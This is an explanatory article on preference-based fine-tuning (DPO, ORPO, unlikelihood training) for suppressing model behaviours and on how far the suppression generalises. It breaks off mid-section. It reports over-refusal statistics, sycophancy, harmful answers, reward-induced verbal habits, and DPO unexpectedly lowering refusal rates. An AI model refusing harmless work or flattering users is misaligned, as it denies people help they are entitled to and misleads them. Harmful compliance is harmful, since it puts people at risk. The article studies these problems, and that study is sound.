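# Preference-based fine-tuning to suppress model behaviours, and how far the suppression generalises

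## What is being suppressed, and how is success measured?

Preference-based fine-tuning changes how a language model answers by training it on comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response is better. Developers use this data to encourage behaviour they want and to reduce behaviour they don't, such as giving dangerous instructions, refusing needlessly, flattering users, or repeating stock phrases. A behaviour that becomes rare on the training prompts may still appear on other prompts, and the training may also remove it where users wanted it.

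### Probabilities, examples and pairs

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. The product shrinks with every token, so researchers usually work with logarithms, and often with the average per token. For a prompt x and a response y of m tokens, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, define the average log-likelihood as

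$$\log P(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y<sub><t</sub> stands for the tokens before position t. The choice between total and average matters. A three-token response with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a total probability of 0.36 and an average log-likelihood of −0.34. Ten tokens at 0.9 each come to a slightly lower total, 0.35, but a much better average, −0.11.

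Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of example responses. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the example tokens. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of these tokens lowers that of some others, but Hong and colleagues point out that the loss does not directly penalise any particular alternative. Developers therefore cannot use it to specify a response that the model should avoid.

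A preference pair consists of a prompt with a favoured and a disfavoured response, the latter serving as an example of the behaviour to suppress. Training methods use these pairs differently. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a penalty on the disfavoured response. DPO widens the gap in likelihood between the two responses, relative to a frozen copy of the model. Reinforcement learning typically uses the pairs to train a separate reward model, which then grades new responses. These methods can give quite different results on the same data.

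In preference training, a model can learn only from the difference between the two responses in a pair. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. Adding 7,000 machine-translated pairs to 3,000 human-corrected ones improved the supervised stage a good deal, but over-refusal after DPO stayed at 11.0%. They attribute this to the added pairs contrasting two safe responses of different quality, which gave DPO little information about the boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

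### The behaviours

Harmful answers are the most studied target. The usual measure is the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and developers often create it while suppressing harmful answers. Standard tests count a refusal as wrong only if the prompt is plainly safe. *Blind Refusal* (2026) argues that these tests miss some errors, because a model may also be wrong to refuse help with getting round unjust or absurd rules, even though such requests involve rule-breaking.

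Sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy to agree with or flatter the user. A model might praise a weak essay because its author seems proud of it, or drop a correct answer as soon as the user objects.

Some verbal habits are harmless but become tiresome with repetition. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing by the model Gemma-3-12B with human text and found the name "Elara" about 85,000 times more often in the model's writing. Such habits also reach finished products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how models from GPT-5.1 onward used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. The cause was a reward signal, so this habit came from reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the signal was meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality and happened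 to favour creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions. The other third appeared in modes that the signal was never meant for.

### One request, two labels

The question "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a running program, but Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) report in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* that Llama-2, an older model from Meta, refused to advise on harming "any living being, including a Python process". Suppose a developer pairs this refusal with a response that gives the command. If the developer labels the command as the preferred response, training on the pair makes the refusal less likely relative to the command, and the developer is suppressing over-refusal. Reversing the label would train the model to refuse.

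The loss has no term for whether a request is harmless. That judgement enters only through the preference labels, each of which covers one prompt. The model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises, and a set of preference pairs is usually compatible with several rules. After training on enough pairs that favour refusal, a model may refuse only dangerous requests, or any request that contains the word "kill", or nearly everything.

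### Four tests, from near to far

*Held-out prompts* come from the same source as the training prompts but were not used in training. They show whether what the model learned extends beyond its training examples. They are the easiest test to pass because they share the source's topics and phrasing.

*Shifted prompts* come from a different source or are of a different kind. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained models partly on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful prompts with paired responses, and then tested them on its held-out part and on two other collections. Their ORPO model had a harmful-answer rate of 7.4% on the held-out prompts and of 39.0% and 50.1% on the other two collections. Testing only on the held-out prompts would have made the problem look nearly solved. However, as Janiak and colleagues acknowledge, it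 is hard to say how much a new source differs from the old one, because safety collections all try to cover a wide range of harms.

*Reworded prompts* keep the request but change its form, such as by paraphrasing it, translating it or placing it in a fictional frame. The request may itself come from the training data. A failure here is easier to interpret than a failure on shifted prompts because the request is the same, so the suppression must have depended on its form. The ordering is rough here, since a light paraphrase can be closer to the training data than a new topic is.

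*Multi-turn conversations* put other messages before the request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave nine commercial models 60 requests for a negative opinion about some class of real institutions. When one harmless factual question came first, all nine models complied less often, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. An earlier refusal could raise compliance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after it had refused a more extreme version of the same request. Jordan did not train these models, so the result is not evidence about any training method, but it shows that a model's score on single prompts can be a poor predictor of how it handles the same requests inside a conversation.

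### Falling short and spreading too far

Suppression can fail on any of these tests by missing new cases of the unwanted behaviour, or by also suppressing the behaviour where it was right.

| Behaviour suppressed | Suppression falls short | Suppression spreads too far |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | A new harmful request gets an answer | A harmless request gets a refusal |
| Over-refusal | A new harmless request gets a refusal | A harmful request gets an answer |
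| Sycophancy | The model endorses an error on a new subject | The model contradicts a user who is right |
| Verbal habits | The phrase returns in another genre | The word is missing where the prompt calls for it |

Paech and colleagues give an example of the last kind. A model that overuses "tapestry" should use it less, but not when someone asks for an essay about tapestries. Crude methods suppress much more than the intended word. If a model splits "catatonic" into the tokens "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" during generation, which requires no training, also blocks every other word that starts with that token.

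The same thing happened to refusals in the Hausa study. The model refused 9.6% of harmless Hausa prompts before training and 40.5% after supervised fine-tuning on the human-corrected refusals.

### Scoring what the model writes

All these rates depend on the person or program that judges whether an answer is a refusal and whether it is harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automatic scorers to the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under an attack designed to elicit harmful output. The harmful-answer rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the scorer and the model. A human annotator using written criteria found rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. There was only one annotator, so these labels are a reference point, not ground truth.

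The simplest method looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as harmful. This includes harmless answers that don't refuse, such as an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla in response to a request for fake news. Phrase matching missed 7 of the 48 answers the annotator judged harmful and counted 27 others as harmful. It can also miss a harmful answer when the model apologises and then helps. The labelling rules in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) deal with this by counting any answer that gives usable harmful help as harmful, whatever else it says. They also set aside repetitive or unclear answers, so the refusal rate and the harmful-answer rate need not add up to 100%.

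Most researchers now use another model to judge responses, either a classifier trained on fixed categories of harm or a general model with written instructions, and the errors depend on which scorer they use. OpenAI's moderation classifier missed 35 of the 48 harmful answers and flagged 45 others. It scores the response without the request, flags some refusals because they mention bombs, and has no category for misinformation. A general model given a yes-or-no question and explicit criteria agreed most closely with the annotator's labels. The cutoff on a rating scale also changes the result. On one set of ratings from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%. Two of the scorers also ranked the two Llama models in opposite orders.

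Judges agree much more closely on refusals than on harm. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judge models from different developers to assess 21 open-weight models. The two judges' measurements correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal rates but only 0.356 for harmful-answer rates. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge found a harmful-answer rate of 0.11% and the other 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

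Broken text makes every scorer of this sort less reliable. In the Hausa study, the untrained model already refused 100% of harmful prompts, but the judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low in quality. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the model was mostly too weak in Hausa to produce anything harmful. Scores for commercial products can also mislead, because some refusals come from a separate filter around the model. Jordan logged these blocks separately, and a test that does not will wrongly attribute them to the model's training.

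### Scoring without writing

A third method compares log-probabilities and generates no text at all. The researcher fixes a refusal and a helpful answer for each prompt and computes

$$\text{margin} = \log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log P(\text{helpful answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) averages this margin over held-out harmless prompts, where a positive value means that the refusal is the more likely of the two. Measuring the margin requires no judge and can detect changes too small to alter any written answer. It can also help show whether a model may be refusing more because refusals in general have become more likely or because one stock sentence has, which a refusal rate can't distinguish. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) does this by scoring a model's own most common refusals alongside generic ones.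 One of the models it examined used a single sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that.", for all its flat refusals of harmless prompts.

The weakness of this measure is that it uses a fixed sentence to represent everything the model might write. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested how well the probability of the opening "I can't" separated the prompts a small Llama model refused from those it answered. The score was 0.764, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found a larger mismatch in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026). Ouro-1.4B gave a complying sentence a higher probability than a fixed refusal on 89.5% of harmful prompts, yet it refused 88.7% of them when it wrote its own answers. A plausible reason is that the model refuses in words other than the ones the researchers chose.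 Azizi and colleagues therefore use the measure only to compare settings of one model, not to judge how safe the model is.

### Why one rate is not enough

A model can reach a harmful-answer rate of zero by refusing everything, or an over-refusal rate of zero by refusing nothing, so neither rate alone shows whether a model is both safe and useful. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.032) across 21 models on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and some harmful prompts.

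| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata, a model built for India, refuses two in five harmless prompts and still answers more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Even so, a developer may not be able to lower one rate without affecting the other. The correlation is across finished models from different makers, and within one training run the two rates can be tightly linked. When Janiak and colleagues tuned their reinforcement learning, false refusals rose steeply if they let the model drift too far from its starting point.

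Azizi and colleagues combine the two concerns into one number, the refusal gap. They take the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and subtract the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. The gap is zero if the model refuses every prompt, and also if it refuses none. In their experiments, they used Ouro, which passes its internal state through the same layers four times, though operators can run fewer passes to save computation. After supervised fine-tuning on refusals, the model run with a single pass gave harmful answers to only 0.9% of harmful prompts, but it also refused 86.5% of harmless ones, which left a gap of only 0.118. Both refusal rates still need to be reported alongside the gap, because rates of 90% and 40% give the same gap as 50% and 0%, even though the two models would be very different to use.

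The harmless prompts also have to be hard enough. Jordan tested six commercial models in August 2026 and found the older over-refusal collections close to saturated, so a low refusal rate on them no longer distinguishes such models. For verbal habits, the second measure is writing quality instead of over-refusal. Paech and colleagues found that DPO removed 80 to 82% of the listed phrases from Gemma-3-12B's output on held-out prompts, while a judge model's rating of the prose fell by 6 to 15 points out of 100.

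## How does a penalty on disfavoured responses work?

Training a model only on favoured responses can make disfavoured ones more likely too. Hong and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta, on the favoured responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two responses. They tracked the log-probability of both kinds of response. Both rose together, and the disfavoured responses were sometimes more probable than the favoured ones.

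Both replies in a pair answer the same message, in a similar style and often in many of the same words, so training on the favoured reply will raise the probability of both while the model is still learning what a reply looks like. The supervised loss lowers the probability of the alternatives to each example token, but only at that position in that example. A disfavoured reply soon diverges from the example, and no term in the loss applies to the rest of it. Hong and colleagues concluded that the loss needed an explicit penalty on disfavoured replies.

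### Unlikelihood training

Such penalties began as a cure for repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, had a model that always wrote its most probable next token. On average, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They kept the supervised loss and added a second term at each position t:

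$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

x<sub>t</sub> is the correct next token, x<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the text before it, C<sub>t</sub> is a set of tokens to discourage, and α is the penalty's weight. To reduce repetition, C<sub>t</sub> can contain every token that has already appeared except the correct one. If the model gives an unwanted token probability p, the penalty before weighting is −log(1 − p), which is 0.01 when p is 0.01, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.99. The penalty is therefore tiny for unwanted tokens the model would hardly ever choose and large for those it is very likely to choose.

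Welleck and colleagues point out that this penalty acts only after passages from the training text, which matters for generalisation because a model writing on its own soon produces passages that the training text doesn't contain. They therefore also had the model write continuations and penalised the repeats in them. Fewer than 1,500 such updates reduced repetition substantially.

In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) extended the penalty from single tokens to whole replies. They fine-tuned a model on consistent replies and penalised every token of replies that contradicted an earlier statement. On test pairs, the model rated a neutral reply above a contradictory one 18% of the time with supervised training alone and 78% of the time with the penalty added. The typical per-token probability of a contradiction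 fell from 0.08 to 0.004, while that of a neutral reply barely changed.

One example from Li and colleagues suggests that the model learned more than a list of banned sentences. The per-token probability of "I love running" fell from 0.039 to 0.004 after a speaker had said they did not like running, but rose from 0.038 to 0.32 after a speaker had said they did. The effect was weaker in full dialogues, where the model preferred the neutral reply 70% of the time, up from 37%. For contradictions, Li and colleagues measured only the probability of given replies, not how often the model contradicted itself when writing freely.

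### From unlikelihood to DPO

The most direct way to use a preference pair is to raise the log-probability of the favoured response and lower that of the disfavoured one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tried this as a baseline in *Direct Preference Optimization*. When asked to summarise a forum post, the model wrote the word "when" over and over. They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of likelihood. A log-probability has no lower bound, so halving a probability of one in a billion reduces the loss as much as halving a probability of one half. Although the baseline is called "unlikelihood", it lacks the natural stopping point of −log(1 − p), a loss that is already close to zero when p is small.

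Their own method, DPO, starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. That goal is to maximise a reward r(x, y) for response y to prompt x, minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from a reference model. The best possible model for this goal has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The symbol π stands for the probability of a whole response, with no averaging over its length, and π<sub>ref</sub> is that probability under the reference model. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. However, solving for the reward gives

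$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. A standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only that difference. It puts the chance that people prefer the first response at σ(difference), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Writing y<sub>w</sub> for the favoured response, y<sub>l</sub> for the disfavoured one and π<sub>θ</sub> for the model in training, with weights θ, the loss for one pair is

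$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta M), \qquad M = \bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr] - \bigl[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\bigr]$$

M measures how much further apart the two responses are than they were in the reference model. DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, only a fixed set of pairs. Its gradient is

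$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr]$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, which raises the probability of the favoured response and lowers that of the disfavoured one. The factor σ(−βM) sets the strength of this update. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that the factor is exactly one half for every pair at the start, when the model and the reference are identical. With β at 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, it drops to about 0.07 when M reaches 26. For two responses of 100 tokens each, an M of 26 is a relative shift of only about a quarter of a unit of log-probability per token. This decreasing weight keeps DPO from behaving like the blunt baseline, and Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without it can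 make the model degenerate.

The two bracketed gradients have equal weight, so any opening words that the responses share cancel out, and training acts only from the first word where they differ. The loss depends only on the gap. According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), it can reach its lowest values when the disfavoured response's probability is near zero, whatever the probability of the favoured one. The favoured response's probability can therefore fall during training, which is called likelihood displacement.

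### ORPO, step by step

ORPO begins with the average log-likelihood from the previous section. P(y | x) is therefore the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, a kind of typical per-token probability. The next step turns it into odds:

$$\text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

A P of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and 0.8 gives odds of 4. Hong and colleagues read odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to write the response than not to write it. That isn't literally true here, because the averaged P is not a strict probability, as Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. A 100-token response with P = 0.5 has odds of 1, but the model's chance of writing exactly that response is about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The averaging is still necessary because without it, P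 would be so small for any long response that 1 − P would be practically 1, and the odds would be practically the same as the probability.

The odds ratio compares the two responses, and the penalty is the negative log-sigmoid of its logarithm:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma(\log \text{OR}) = \log\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{\text{OR}}\right)$$

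The penalty is large when the disfavoured response has the higher odds and approaches zero as the favoured one pulls ahead. ORPO adds it to the ordinary supervised loss on the favoured response, with a weight λ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w \mid x) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$$

Gorbatovski and colleagues rewrote the penalty in a way that shows its descent from unlikelihood training. With P<sub>w</sub> and P<sub>l</sub> for the two values of P,

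$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log P_w - \log(1 - P_l) + \log\bigl[P_w(1-P_l) + P_l(1-P_w)\bigr]$$

The first part is a supervised loss, and the second is an unlikelihood penalty on the whole disfavoured response. The third links them, so that how strongly training pushes the model depends on how well it already separates the favoured response from the disfavoured one. A related method called ASFT omits the third part. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each penalty after a separate supervised stage, then tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of a stronger model. The model trained with the third part won 24.1% of comparisons, and the one trained without it won 16.4%. The researchers hypothesise that, without the third part, training uses the model's limited capacity on pairs that it already ranks correctly.

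### Which way the gradient pushes

The derivation takes three steps. First, the penalty's slope with respect to log OR is −1/(1 + OR). Call the positive part δ:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{1 + \text{OR}}$$

Second, the log-odds are log P − log(1 − P). Differentiating both terms gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log \text{odds} = \nabla_\theta \log P + \frac{P}{1-P}\,\nabla_\theta \log P = \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P}{1 - P}$$

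Third, combining the two gives the gradient of the penalty:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\,\delta\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta \log P(y_w \mid x)}{1 - P(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P(y_l \mid x)}{1 - P(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

Because training moves against the gradient, the penalty makes the favoured response more likely and the disfavoured one less likely. Hong and colleagues print this formula without the leading minus sign, which would reverse both effects, because they differentiated log σ instead of −log σ. The error probably did not affect their experiments, because they print the loss correctly and training software normally computes the gradient from the loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues give the gradient with the right sign.

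The factor 1/(1 − P) amplifies the gradient most when the likelihood P is high. It is 1.1 at P = 0.1, 2 at P = 0.5 and 10 at P = 0.9. For a given δ, the penalty therefore has the largest gradient for disfavoured responses to which the model assigns a high probability. The paper makes another error here, describing the factor as amplifying the gradient when the likelihood is low.

### A worked pair

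Suppose the favoured response has P = 0.5 and the disfavoured one P = 0.4. Their odds are 1 and 0.667, so the odds ratio is 1.5, the penalty is log(1 + 1/1.5) = 0.511, and δ is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The table shows this pair, two possible later states of it, and another pair in which the model gives the disfavoured response the higher probability. The last two columns give δ/(1 − P) for each response, which is the full weight of the push on that response before multiplying by λ.

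| P, favoured | P, disfavoured | Odds ratio | Penalty | δ | Push up on favoured | Push down on disfavoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.916 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.511 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 13.5 | 0.071 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 13.5 | 0.071 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

The last two rows have the same penalty. In the third row, training has cut the disfavoured response's probability from 0.4 to 0.1. In the fourth, that probability is unchanged, and the whole improvement comes from the favoured response becoming more probable. A low ORPO penalty therefore shows that the model gives the favoured response a higher probability than the disfavoured one, but not that the disfavoured response has become rarer than before training.

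### How heavy is the penalty?

Hong and colleagues used a small weight λ in their main models: 0.25 for Phi-2, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.1 for Mistral. For the pair at 0.5 and 0.4, a λ of 0.1 shrinks the downward push on the disfavoured response to 0.07. The upward push on the favoured response is 1.08, about 16 times as strong, and nearly all of it comes from the supervised term. The OPT-350M run showed that supervised training can also make similar responses more likely, so a penalty this small may only slow that increase.

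Hong and colleagues varied λ, the weight on the penalty, when training Mistral on UltraFeedback, a public preference collection for general instructions. At 0.1, the favoured responses became more probable, but the disfavoured ones did not become less probable, and the two stayed close together. At 0.5, the favoured responses became more probable and the disfavoured ones less. At 1.0, both became less probable while the gap between them widened. The right weight varies from case to case. On OPT-350M with HH-RLHF, a λ of 1.0 made the disfavoured responses less probable, while the favoured ones rose in probability about as much as under supervised training alone.

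Raising the penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 1.0 also lowered Mistral's benchmark scores on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, where questions tend to have one right answer, and raised its scores on roleplay and the humanities. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that a large λ fits the model too closely to the favoured responses in the training set.

Readers comparing studies should check which number a paper calls "beta". In TRL, a widely used training library, "beta" is the setting for λ, as the code example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows. The β in DPO is a separate number that scales the quantity inside the sigmoid.

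### Why odds and not probabilities?

A simpler penalty would use the probability ratio P<sub>w</sub>/P<sub>l</sub> in place of the odds ratio. Hong and colleagues rejected it because it requires too much contrast between the two responses. Either ratio has to reach 13.5 to bring the penalty down to 0.071. If the favoured response has P = 0.6, the odds ratio reaches 13.5 when the disfavoured response falls to P = 0.1, but the probability ratio requires a fall to 0.044. They argue that in one-stage training, where the model is still learning the domain, pushing disfavoured tokens down too far can damage its general writing.

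They support the argument with a simulation and a training run. In the simulation, they drew 50,000 pairs of probabilities at random between 0 and 1. The log odds ratio spread over a wider range than the log probability ratio, so less extreme probabilities were enough to produce a given value. In the training run, training with the probability ratio quickly pushed the average log-probability of disfavoured responses below −4, which is a per-token probability under 0.02. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

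This case for the odds ratio is limited. Random draws between 0 and 1 include many high values, and the two ratios differ much only when P is fairly high. For probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the probability ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.02. The training comparison also used the same settings for both penalties, although a stronger penalty might just need a smaller weight. Gorbatovski and colleagues applied the methods after a separate supervised stage and tuned each one. They found no consistent difference between scores based on odds and scores based on DPO's ratio to a reference model.

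### ORPO and DPO compared

| | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the model with | A frozen reference model | Nothing outside the model |
| Supervised term in the loss | No | Yes |
| Response score | Total log-probability relative to the reference | Log-odds of the per-token average |
| Weight on a pair at the start | One half for every pair | Depends on the model's current odds |
| Forward passes per pair | Four | Two |

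If a model already assigns 0.6 to the favoured response and 0.1 to the disfavoured one, ORPO gives the pair a starting weight δ of only 0.07. DPO starts every pair at one half because it measures change from the reference model, so it pushes the disfavoured response down further even if it was already rare.

ORPO uses the supervised term in place of a reference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes this term as the anchor that keeps the model close to reasonable text. It ties the model to the favoured responses in the data, whereas DPO's reference model ties it to its own earlier behaviour. Neither anchor guarantees that the favoured response stays probable, as the Mistral run at λ = 1.0 showed.

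Dropping the reference model saves computation, because DPO runs both responses through two models and ORPO runs them through only one. The *Guide* puts the memory saving at 50%, which is probably too high, because the model in training also needs memory for gradients and optimiser data and the frozen reference model does not. Developers can reduce DPO's extra computation by calculating the reference probabilities once in advance, since neither the pairs nor the reference model changes.

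It is less clear which method gives better models. In Hong and colleagues' tests on HH-RLHF, a reward model scored ORPO's answers above DPO's 41.7% of the time for a 125-million-parameter model and 70.9% of the time for a 1.3-billion-parameter one. But their DPO version of Llama-2 produced output they could not evaluate, so their DPO baseline may have been weak. ORPO's answers were also less varied when the models answered the same prompt several times, though the difference was clear only for Phi-2 and slight for Llama-2.

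Gorbatovski and colleagues compared ORPO and DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. One-stage ORPO won 14.8% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, while DPO won 23.4%. When they removed the supervised term from ORPO and ran supervised fine-tuning first as a separate stage, ORPO reached 24.1%, about the same as DPO. One-stage training thus lowered response quality. These scores measure general helpfulness, so they don't show which method is better at suppressing a particular behaviour.

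### Once a pair is separated

Both losses push less on a pair as the model learns it. In the worked example, δ falls from 0.4 to 0.07, and further passes over the same pair change the model less and less. This weakening is useful, because a constant push could again produce a model that writes only "when". Developers can slow it down, however. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a scaling factor β to ORPO, giving −log σ(β log OR). With β at 0.1, the weight on a pair with an odds ratio of 13.5 is still 87% of the weight at an odds ratio of 1, compared with 14% in the original version. Tuning β raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by about 3.5 points.

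But the fading depends only on progress on the training pairs. Every term in either loss contains a training prompt and its two responses, so behaviour on other prompts changes only because the same weights produce all the model's answers. In the Python example, one model might learn the harmless meaning of "kill" in computing, while another learns to answer only that sentence. Both can have the same loss and the same small gradient, so further training would do little to move the second model towards the first solution.

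Developers can also compute the loss on pairs held out of training, and Hong and colleagues chose most of their final models by such an evaluation loss. This would expose a model that had merely memorised its training pairs. But it tests the model only on held-out prompts, and Janiak and colleagues' ORPO model did much better on held-out prompts than on other collections.

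## What happens to responses the penalty does not name?

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so when training makes a disfavoured response less likely, other responses must become more likely. A preference pair contains only two responses, and the loss does not fully determine how the probabilities of the others change.

### An invented example

Suppose a model answers a dangerous request in one of three ways: a polite refusal with probability 0.50, a curt refusal with probability 0.30, or a harmful answer with probability 0.20. A developer who wants more polite refusals labels the polite refusal as preferred and the curt one as rejected, then trains the model with DPO at β = 1. The table shows two possible results.

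| | Polite refusal | Curt refusal | Harmful answer | All refusals | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| Result A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.189 |
| Result B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.189 |

In both results the ratio between the two refusals has gone from 5:3 to 8:1, so the DPO loss is the same. But the model refuses 90% of the time in result B and only 45% of the time in result A. In result A even the favoured response has become less likely, which is called likelihood displacement. Training accuracy would not show this fall either. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines accuracy as how often the ratio has shifted towards the favoured response relative to the reference model, and both results would score 100%.

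The reference model does not rule out result A, even though the derivation of DPO starts from a goal that penalises drift away from that model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same loss also follows from a weaker goal, which penalises drift only on the responses in the training data. If some response outside the data deserves at least as high a reward as those inside it, the best solution to the weaker goal cuts every response in the data, including the favoured ones, to at most 37% (1/e) of its reference probability. This condition is likely to hold when the data contain two responses per prompt.

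Displacement, in which favoured responses lose probability during training, is common in practice. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. Of the favoured summaries that lost probability in the first pass over the data, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average probabilities of favoured and disfavoured responses both fell on a test set as well.

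### Training a model to refuse can make it refuse less

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced something like result A in real models. They wanted Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a public test collection, so the data were on-policy. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. When the labels differed, the refusal was the preferred response. When they matched, a reward model chose the preferred response. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

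After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. A failure to generalise does not explain the drop, because the models got worse even on the prompts they were trained on. The reward model's choices do not explain it either, since breaking ties at random gave similar results.

Razin and colleagues also reproduced the effect in runs that each used a single prompt and one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In all their runs of this kind, the probability of the preferred word fell by at least 0.21 at its lowest point.

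Some of these shifts were harmless. Llama-3-8B trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" almost stopped writing "Yes", but the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the favoured one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

### Why similar responses cause trouble

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, called its unembedding. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products (the inner product, written ⟨ , ⟩) gives the token's score, or logit. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

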